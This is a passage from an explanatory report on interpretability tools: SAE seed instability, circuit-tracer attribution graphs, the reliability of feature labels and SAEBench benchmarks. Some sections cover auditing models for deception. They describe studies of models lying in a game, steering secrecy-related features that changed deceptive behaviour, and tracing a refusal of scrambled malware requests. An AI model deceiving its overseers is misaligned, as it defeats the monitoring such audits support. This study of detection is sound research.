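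The large activations cause the reversal. An SAE can build the dominant direction from many different combinations of features, and different seeds lead to different combinations. In Qwen2.5 7B, 6% of the top 50 features recurred across seeds when the selection rule was TopK, 32% with JumpReLU, and 97% with ReLU and an L1 penalty. The two Gemma 2 models did not show the reversal, and about three quarters of their top features recurred with JumpReLU. Qwen-Scope may also avoid the reversal despite using TopK, because Alibaba filtered out the large activations before training.

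Users would need a second version of a released SAE to check this. Li trained a set of SAEs with different seeds because "no public release offers a second training seed". Gemma Scope 2 may be a partial exception. A note in its technical paper mentions additional random seeds at the selected depths, for one combination of width and L0. The model card for the 4B chat model describes the available folders, widths and L0 settings but does not mention seeds. Even if the extra seeds are available, users could check only findings from SAEs with that combination.

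Users who have an SAE from only one training run can still avoid the features most likely to be accidents of training. Delisle and Tan excluded every feature that pointed even slightly along the dominant direction, which removed less than 4% of the active dictionary. Of the 50 most important features that remained, between 77% and 96% recurred in other runs. Users can apply this method with only the released SAE and a sample of the model's activations. Developers could go further by training several SAEs and combining them. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the features that recurred most often across their runs. After brief additional training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

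## What does a developer's circuit-tracing tool show, and what does it leave out?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how they affect one another. Circuit tracing tries to work that out for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version of the method, which builds on earlier work by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda. The open library circuit-tracer runs the same algorithm on models anyone can download. Its attribution graphs simplify the model's computation, and some of the simplifications are built into the calculation, so users cannot switch them off.

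### How the library builds a graph

The library first loads a transcoder for every MLP block in the model and uses the transcoders' features in place of the MLPs' neurons. A feature in a per-layer transcoder contributes only to the output of its own layer's MLP, while one in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs.

Transcoders make errors that add up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They had picked prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

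To match the real model more closely on each prompt, the method adds back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version as a fixed error term. It also holds the attention patterns and the normalisation factors, which rescale activations, at their values from the model's normal run. The adjusted model then reproduces every activation and output exactly. But the error terms guarantee this even for a bad transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

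The graph has four kinds of nodes: input tokens, active features, error terms and candidate next tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is how active s is, d_s,ℓ is the direction that s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that t reads. J_ℓ describes how the model carries information from where s writes at layer ℓ to where t reads, through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. For a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term. The weights of all the edges entering a feature add up to its score before the selection rule applies.

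For example, suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 6, attention passes on half of what it writes, and a "say Austin" feature picks up 0.4 of what arrives. The edge from Texas to "say Austin" is 6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. If a "capital" feature adds 0.5 and an error term adds 0.3, the inputs to "say Austin" total 2.0, and 60% of that comes from Texas. The calculation takes the attention share of one half as given.

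The library traces edges back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the library prunes the graph. It makes all edge weights positive and scales them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length. According to the documentation for *circuit-tracer*, the default settings keep the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output and the edges that account for 98%. Users then group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and test their reading of the graph by changing features while the model runs.

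### The Dallas prompt from input to output

The paper on *circuit-tracer* applies the method to Gemma 2 2B with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". It links to an annotated graph on Neuronpedia, in which the computation starts at three words. Five features at "capital", in layers 1 to 15, represent the idea of a capital, and two features at "state" represent a state. At "Dallas", the annotators grouped six features between layers 4 and 20 under the label "Texas". Attention carries information from these positions to the last token, "is", where four features that promote the names of capital cities and one of the Texas features together favour "Austin".

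Hanna, Piotrowski and their co-authors tested this reading on a slightly reworded prompt. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original activation. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%.

The test shows that these features can determine which state's capital Gemma names. It is weaker evidence about how much Gemma normally relies on them, because the changes were much larger than any in ordinary use. The model also seems to have a second route to the answer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found "shortcut" paths that run from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, which they reported in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, the August 2025 joint review by the five organisations that had compared transcoder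 designs. The usual summary of the graph, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, leaves these paths out.

### Why attention moved where it did

The Dallas graph shows what information attention carried from "Dallas" to the last token, but it cannot show why the last token attended to "Dallas", because the method treats the attention pattern as fixed.

For some prompts, the graph leaves out the most important step, which Ameisen and colleagues write makes it "essentially useless" in those cases. One of their examples is a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Language models typically complete it by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word that followed. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that the model then output "Sally". In another example, the researchers asked Claude in what year the Second World War ended and offered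 three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking B as correct, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Ameisen and colleagues also held attention patterns fixed in their intervention tests, so neither the graph nor the tests could show whether changing a feature would redirect the model's attention.

Attention is harder to explain than MLPs because it depends on pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. If each token has a hundred active features, every pair of tokens has 10,000 feature pairs to consider, and the computation may be split across several attention heads.

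### Errors, pruning and inactive features

An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. When a path leads back to one, the user learns that something outside the transcoder's features affected the result, but not what it was or where it came from. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a request for password-stealing malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Safety reviewers often want to study disguised requests like this one, but such requests are unusual text, which transcoders handle worst.

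Pruning removes more of the computation, though users can control how much. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, where 1 would mean that errors and removed nodes contributed nothing. A setting that pruned less raised the score to 0.87 but left 236 nodes to interpret. Many contributions that are each small enough to prune can matter together.

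By default, the graph omits inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar people and facts switch off Claude's "can't answer" features. If the model invents an answer, part of the explanation is that its "can't answer" features were inactive, which the graph doesn't show. A reviewer who wants to know why a model failed to refuse a dangerous request would face the same problem. One remedy is to compare two similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the fictional Michael Batkin, and add features that were active in only one of them.

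Long prompts are a practical problem because the number of active features grows with their length. The library keeps at most 7,500 features by default, and in August 2025 Neuronpedia limited prompts to 64 tokens, according to Lin. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which used the library and Gemma Scope transcoders to judge whether model-written code was correct, skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters. A coding agent's session can be thousands of times that length.

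### One prompt at a time

A graph describes one run of the model. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an "execution trace", a record of what a program did with a particular input. They note that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general.

Combining graphs is difficult because the active features change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher who grouped the "say during" features on one prompt would have to repeat the work on the next.

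Transcoders can also break one general mechanism into many specific ones. Other researchers had found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Graphs for addition instead show "lookup table" features, such as one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary. Lindsey and colleagues are more critical and describe transcoders as "shattering" the geometry of the model's representations, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire used its own implementation of the method to study how GPT-2 picks a number greater than another. It found narrower features than an earlier study of the same behaviour, and the joint review suggests that the transcoders' preference for sparsity was the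 likely cause.

### How much of the computation the graphs capture

The most informative published figure is probably the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens without passing through an error term. Suppose "Austin" gets 80% of its input from a Texas feature and 20% from an error term, and the Texas feature gets half its input from "Dallas" and half from another error term. Then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the influence traces back to the prompt. The completeness score is more lenient because it counts each explained step even if an error term appears further back.

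For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reported a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, although the completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length probably explains most of the difference in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, about 60% of the influence remains after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7.

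The library offers cross-layer transcoders only for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and gpt-oss-20b, so anyone tracing Qwen3 or Gemma 3 with its ready-made transcoders has to use per-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues measured these scores on Anthropic's 18-layer model, so those values do not apply to Gemma or Qwen. Users can calculate the scores for their own graphs, and a graph published without them is hard to judge.

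A high score would still not prove that the features work the way the model does. Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths partly by merging steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed seven successive steps of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If the model works the way the per-layer graph suggests, the simpler cross-layer graph is less accurate.

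Interventions on the real model test the graph more directly. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good enough for choosing what to test next. They also made the same changes in the real model and in the adjusted model behind the graph. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged badly, especially with larger dictionaries. In the case studies, the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get.

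Further training can also improve transcoders on one measure of quality while making them worse on another. The teams behind the joint review trained GPT-2 transcoders further to make the model behave more like the original when it ran on transcoders alone. The divergence between the two models' predictions improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that the divergence matters more, because a replacement model should be able to explain the behaviour on its own. By that measure, transcoders did substantially worse than simplified versions of the model's own neurons.

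### What happens when a feature is switched off

A graph also implies predictions. If a Texas feature adds 1.2 to a "say Austin" feature's score, then removing it should lower that score by 1.2. Li tested such predictions in November 2026 on the public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. Switching off one feature usually changed which features were selected at the next layer.

An ordinary attribution graph assumes that the SAE will keep the same features active. Suppose an SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero, and features A, B and C score 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9. Switching off an earlier feature lowers B's score by 0.3. The graph correctly predicts that B's score will fall to 1.7, but it also predicts that B will stay active and C will stay at zero. Because C now outscores B, the SAE instead sets B to zero and keeps C at 1.9.

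Li's correction, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then repeats the selection. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, it reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. The improvement came almost entirely from repeating the selection.

The margin graph nevertheless predicted the model's output less well than the ordinary graph. Li used sentences in which the model had to choose the verb form that agreed with the subject, and measured how far each graph misjudged the effect of switching off a feature. The average error was 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from assuming no effect. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's description of the activation changes more than the activation itself. In the real model, a change in the reconstruction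 error cancels the excess, but Li's test held the reconstruction error fixed.

The problem was small with ReLU SAEs, which keep every positive score. The median error was 0.075 for the ordinary graph and 0.022 for the margin graph. A feature that crosses zero appears or disappears gradually, so a change in which features are selected hardly affects the total.

Li tested this kind of approximation on SAEs, not on Anthropic's library or any transcoder. Still, the result suggests which of the library's graphs deserve more caution. The transcoders trained for the library, which cover Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 1B, use ReLU, so the problem is probably minor for them. Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B use JumpReLU, in which a feature jumps from zero to its threshold value when it becomes active. Li did not measure the effect for JumpReLU, but it could plausibly fall between the effects for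 the other two activation rules.

None of this affects interventions that rerun the real model, because those recompute the selection. Rerunning was also faster in Li's timings on a data-centre graphics processor, taking 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions compared with 10.3 for the margin graph. A reviewer who wants to know what a feature does should therefore switch it off and rerun the model, using the graph mainly to choose which features to test.

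Li's findings also show why it is hard to check one graph against another. When Li translated a graph from one training run into the features of a second run, the translation recovered 85% of the original using all of the second run's features, but only 47% using just the active ones, which are all that a graph normally displays. Two graphs of the same computation can therefore look quite different when related features fall just short of the cutoff in one of them.

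### Who built the library and who maintains it

According to Anthropic, Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, and Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who are listed first on the paper that introduced the method. At Decode Research, Johnny Lin led the work to connect the library to Neuronpedia, and Curt Tigges was the science lead. The first public version therefore came from people working closely with the method's inventors, which helped them implement the method correctly but meant that their version was not an independent check of it.

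EleutherAI released a separate open implementation called Attribute at about the same time. Neuronpedia also accepts graphs made with other code if they follow a file format based on Anthropic's (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the site by mid-June 2025 and more than 7,000 by August.

Hanna was still adding features to the library in April 2026. Decode Research is now in charge of it, so the library's future depends less on Anthropic than it once did. That is fortunate, because *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus away from fully decomposing models. Users should check which copy they install, because version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer on PyPI, the standard download site for Python packages, came from a third party's copy of the repository.

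### How outsiders have changed the method

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the most substantial extension, Lorsa, a trained replacement for attention layers that splits them into many small, rarely active units. It does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP. In a two-layer model, He, Wang and colleagues combined Lorsa with transcoders and recovered the complete mechanism for copying a word that followed an earlier match, the step missing from Anthropic's "Aunt Sally" graph. The model was too small to show much else of interest.

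The OpenMOSS team has since applied this approach to Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets visitors generate the resulting graphs, in which triangles represent attention units and circles represent transcoder features. Lin and colleagues explain that selecting a triangle shows the features, and pairs of features, that made one token attend to another. In a Dallas graph, for example, a user can investigate why the last token attended to "Dallas". The answer depends on a second trained approximation, which has its own errors, and Neuronpedia so far offers it for only one fairly small model.

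Anthropic tried something similar and reported the results in an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where it publishes its interpretability research. Its own replacement for attention layers revealed some recognisable mechanisms, but the results were "always somewhat messy", and the team suspected that it had not optimised the training well. In this case an outside group has released a working tool for a problem that Anthropic had identified but not solved.

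Another approach changes the model instead of the tool. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that each token attends to few others. In ten attribution graphs, the original model needed 16.1 times as many token-to-token links as the altered one to account for 90% of the influence. The altered model's graphs are easier to read, but they don't describe the original, so the method is of limited use for reviewing a model as its developer released it.

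Outsiders have also replaced the transcoders. Researchers at Meta trained their own for *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), which builds a separate graph for each step of a model's written reasoning. Hanna and Meta's Zheng Zhao then extended the library to support these transcoders. Meta's transcoders use TopK, the rule that caused the largest errors in Li's tests. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) modifies that rule so that it selects a set number of active features from all layers combined. Across 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 over a version that selects a fixed number per layer.

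The most radical proposal is to trace the model's own neurons instead of using transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on all their measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and introduces a circuit-tracing method that uses neurons directly. At Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Tigges, now at Goodfire, reached a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). These studies used different models and measures than Ameisen and colleagues did, so they do not settle which approach is better. Tracing neurons would remove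 the transcoder's errors and the need to download one, but a method that holds attention fixed would still not explain why the model attended where it did.

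## Do the labels and quality scores attached to the tools hold up?

Users of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or an attribution graph mostly know its features by their labels. Many labels come with a score for how well they predict when the feature is active, and whole SAEs come with benchmark scores. Outside researchers and toolmakers have tested the labels, the label scores and the benchmarks, and found problems with all three.

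### How a feature gets its label

A labelling program takes the passages that activate a feature most strongly, marks the activating words, and has a language model describe what those words have in common. If the marked words are "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the model might write "mathematical terms".

A second language model, or the same one again, then tests the label on further passages, only some of which activate the feature. Three tests are common:

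- In simulation, the model uses the label to predict how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.
- In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

An AI developer's own model often writes the labels. According to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), Neuronpedia's default labeller for Gemma Scope 2 features is Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Someone who looks up one of these features therefore relies on Google for the model under study, the SAE and the label. Sometimes the same model writes and checks the labels, as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

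*DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) warns that errors can go unnoticed in such a loop. The real activations offer some protection, because a wrong label should lead to wrong predictions. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini's judgements also matched those of human raters 97.3% of the time, which is evidence that language models are competent judges but does not show that the test itself is good.

### How often the labels are right

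Features that respond to a single word are the easiest to label. Cho and colleagues identified 364 of them in GPT-2 Small and found that 64% of the Neuronpedia labels for these features contained the word. With a stricter definition of a single-word feature, the figure rose to 81%. A label can be correct without repeating the word, so these figures probably understate accuracy, but most features are much harder to describe.

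Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to assess a full dictionary of 16,384 Gemma Scope features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each researcher gave final verdicts on about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. By this method, 45% to 51% of the features had good labels. Another 43% to 46% were "noisy", meaning the passages that activated them had no recognisable pattern, so no label could have been right.

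These percentages are rough, because the classifier's verdicts agreed poorly with a more careful assessment of 233 features. On the same features, a rule that Kim and colleagues based only on automatic scores accepted 58% of the noisy ones as well explained. The more careful assessment is not an independent standard, because it was made by one of the authors, who consulted Claude's reasoning.

The researchers also found faults in labels that looked accurate on their own. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", and a second feature was active only on "state". This arbitrary gap became apparent only when a researcher read the two features' passages side by side.

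### The same sentence in another language

Karne tested whether features with accurate labels still respond when the same meaning is expressed in a different form. The test used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian can be written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in their letters. Native speakers checked reworded versions of the sentences.

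Karne ran the sentences through Gemma 3 27B and used Gemma Scope 2 to list the features active at the last token of each. The test included only features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose labels described content rather than grammar or language. Karne then counted how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

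| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on the Serbian sentences about four times as often as on the reworded English ones. For example, a feature labelled "political leaders" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a leader named Hu addressing developing countries, but active on the other three versions.

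Some of the gap between languages comes from the study's design. Karne selected features that were active in English and Russian, which favours those languages, and describes the gap as an upper bound. Selection cannot explain the gap between the two Serbian alphabets, because neither was used to select features. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of language the model saw most often in training. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages in a large public crawl, and most Serbian text online uses the Latin alphabet.

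The test is also stricter than most audits would be, because it counted a feature as a miss if it was active in the middle of a sentence but not at the last token. Karne used SAEs with only 10 to 20 active features per token, so some concepts may have fallen just below the threshold. A more general feature may also have replaced the missing one, but the study did not check for this.

A better labeller would not have solved the problem, since labels from Claude Sonnet gave almost the same results as labels from Gemini Flash Lite. In a manual check of a sample, most labels accurately described the passages that activated their feature most strongly. But the labels did not show where the feature would stop working. Karne proposes that labelling programs draw their passages from several languages, or flag features that respond inconsistently to translations.

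### Searching for a "deception" feature

Suppose an auditor searches Neuronpedia for "deception", finds a feature with that label and runs it on a model's conversations in Serbian. The feature stays inactive. The auditor can't tell from the label whether the model was honest or the feature hardly responds to deception in Serbian. The auditor could first translate known examples of deception into Serbian and check that the feature is active on them.

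The same problem can arise in English. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined Gemma Scope features on transcripts of a game in which models lied. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the examples. Only one feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

A likely reason is that the labels are based on passages of ordinary text. A feature that is active on news stories about political lies gets the label "falsehoods in political speech", but the labelling process doesn't test whether the feature is active when the model itself lies. An auditor may therefore think the label describes a behaviour when it describes a topic.

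Labels can still lead researchers to features that matter. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) tested ten features related to deception and found that steering the pair labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information" (turning them up or down) changed deceptive behaviour significantly more than steering control pairs did. In both studies the most useful labels were about secrecy rather than lying, so an auditor who searched only for "deception" could have missed these features. Steering also showed that the features affected what the model did, which the labels alone could not show.

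### What a high label score means

A label score should be high only if the label is informative. But Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that a simple rule that ignored the label could do better than language models on stored Neuronpedia tests.

The tests were fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia's program had cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the peak fell on the middle token in 91.3% of cases. The program nearly always marked that token. In passages that did not activate the feature, it marked fixed positions that almost never included the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that had read the labels averaged 0.838.

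Neuronpedia had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. A second rule, which only counts the marks and does not depend on the uncertain part of the reconstruction, scored 0.969. Newer tests of Gemma Scope features use longer passages without the centred peak. The counting rule still scored 0.981 on them, against 0.794 for the language models, though that comparison covers only 12 features.

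Chen also found a leak in delphi, an open-source labelling library from EleutherAI. For every feature tested, 10 of the 50 passages used for scoring had also gone to the model that wrote the label.

These results don't show that the language models took the shortcut, and they rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also tested whether the centred passages changed which features scored best, using one commercial model as the scorer, and could not show that they did. The labels do contain information, because on new passages without the positional clue, that model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right labels and 0.013 when it was given labels from other features. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label can score 0.98. Chen recommends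 publishing the best such rule's score next to every label score.

A second problem, which perfect test passages would not fix, is that feature labels can score well even when a model's weights are random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies cannot predict text, yet the labels of their features often scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained model but gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models.

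SAE features from a random network can get high label scores because the network still responds differently to "river" and "bank". An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on "river", and "the word river" is an excellent label for it. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A high label score means that somebody can describe when a feature is active, even if the feature reflects nothing the model learned.

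### How much the scores depend on the procedure

Researchers also use label scores to compare SAE designs and to choose features for closer study. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the scores are steady enough for either purpose. It uses SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a larger open model, and varies the source of the text, the random selection of passages, the model that wrote the label and the label's wording.

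Their main measure was the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between measures how much scores differ from one feature to another, and σ²_within measures how much one feature's score changes when the procedure is repeated. If the first is 0.01 and the second 0.03, the ICC is 0.25, so only a quarter of the variation reflects lasting differences between features. Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor.

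When only the random selection of passages changed, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for Pythia was about zero for simulation, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores in one selection overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the labels affected the scores much less, except in fuzzing.

The SAE's design explained little of the variation in scores. For simulation scores on Pythia, the selection of passages accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%. Design accounted for at most 11% on any measure, for detection on Apertus, where the source of the text accounted for 50%. Some of the effect of the text source may be legitimate, since a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on code, but that reason doesn't apply to the selection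 of passages.

The study did not include Gemma Scope, and it used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, so the exact figures may not apply to Neuronpedia's labels. Either way, a reviewer who plans to pick the ten best-scoring features can easily repeat the scoring with a new random selection and check whether the same ten score highest.

### SAEBench and the people behind it

SAEBench is the standard benchmark for SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced it because researchers had judged most new designs by reconstruction error and sparsity, which do not show whether the features are useful. It has eight measures, and the team published results for more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

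Outsiders and developers' staff built the benchmark together. Its two lead authors worked independently, and three others worked at Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia. The lead authors designed the tests with Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Neel Nanda, who is also an author of both Gemma Scope papers. The work took place in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, with a grant from Open Philanthropy and computing time from the cloud company Lambda. Karvonen and colleagues used the benchmark to score Gemma Scope, so some of the people who made those SAEs also helped to design the tests.

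The most thorough check of SAEBench also came from one of its co-authors, David Chanin of Decode Research, MATS and University College London. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the benchmark's measures of general quality, leaving out unlearning and absorption.

| Measure | What it tests | Outcome of Chanin's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How well the SAE's output can stand in for the activation | Separated SAEs most clearly |
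| Label scores | Whether labels predict when features are active | Steady average; no test on synthetic data possible |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept | Good, especially with more datasets |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can move Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there | Mixed |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few features removes a classifier's bias | Failed |
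| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's features leaves related concepts intact | Failed |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous knowledge | Not audited |
| Absorption | Whether features have arbitrary gaps | Not audited |

### Chanin's three tests

Chanin first ran the measures five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only the random seed changed between runs, so any difference in the scores was noise. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, Chanin calculated that users should take a difference between two single-run scores seriously only if it is at least about 3.93s. The label score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so the label scores of two SAEs need to differ by about 0.016 to meet that threshold.

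That steadiness can be consistent with van der Ben and colleagues' findings because Chanin measured the average over many features. Individual features can change rank from run to run while the average barely moves. Label scores may therefore be steady enough to compare two very different SAEs and still be useless for choosing the best ten features in one of them.

Targeted probe perturbation was far noisier. To compute it, a researcher trains a separate classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions, then deletes the N features that matter most to one classifier and checks whether the others still work. When N was 50, the average score was 0.094, and differences of up to 0.083 could be noise.

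In the second test, Chanin trained new SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and saved copies during training. A sensible measure should rise as training proceeds, but with 500 deleted features, the scores for targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, for example from data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher deletes the features most associated with gender. Even with only 10 deleted features, the spurious correlation removal score fell during training for two of the four SAEs.

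Chanin also trained four variants of one design, with three seeds each, to imitate the small comparisons that most papers make. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, each seed produced a different winner, so a researcher who trained each variant once and published the best result would have been reporting a difference due to chance.

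Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for the third test Chanin used SynthSAEBench, an artificial source of activations that Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had built earlier in 2026. It contains 16,384 features with known directions. Most of them form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. A program picks which features are active, gives each one a strength and adds them up. The SAE receives only the sum, and researchers can then compare what it learned with the true directions.

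Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data and ranked them by how closely their features matched the true ones. The rank correlation between benchmark score and true quality reached 0.87 on some sparse probing tasks. For targeted probe perturbation with 10 deleted features, it was −0.03, or no relationship. For spurious correlation removal, it was 0.65 with 10 deleted features but −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to score worse when 500 features were deleted. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions. Even with 10 deleted features, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal.

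The most reliable measure overall was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing from a comparison between SAEs and simpler methods. It uses 113 datasets where the original used five, and its score varied by only about 0.2% between runs. It still did not reliably separate variants of the same design. The synthetic data also relies on the same assumption as SAEs, that a model's true features are directions that add together. If real models work differently, a measure could do well on this data and still give misleading results on real models.

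All of these audits depended on public artifacts. Karne worked at Columbia University, and van der Ben and colleagues worked at ETH Zürich. Kim's team included three university researchers and one from Samsung. Chen could find the positional shortcut because Neuronpedia had stored the language models' individual answers. Chanin has published the code and the saved SAEs, so others can repeat the audit or test new measures on the same material.

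The failed measures affect how far earlier comparisons can be trusted. Karvonen and colleagues had found that Matryoshka SAEs, the design that Google DeepMind later adapted for Gemma Scope 2, did best on five of the eight measures. Two of those five, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, are measures that failed. The other three were absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin's audit did not examine the result on absorption, the fault that Matryoshka training is meant to prevent.

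## Do released datasets and test scenarios steer what outside researchers look for?

Labels and benchmark scores affect how researchers interpret a model's features, but researchers also have to choose which behaviours to look for. AI developers have partly decided this in advance by releasing material such as test scenarios, scoring rubrics and models with deliberately planted flaws.

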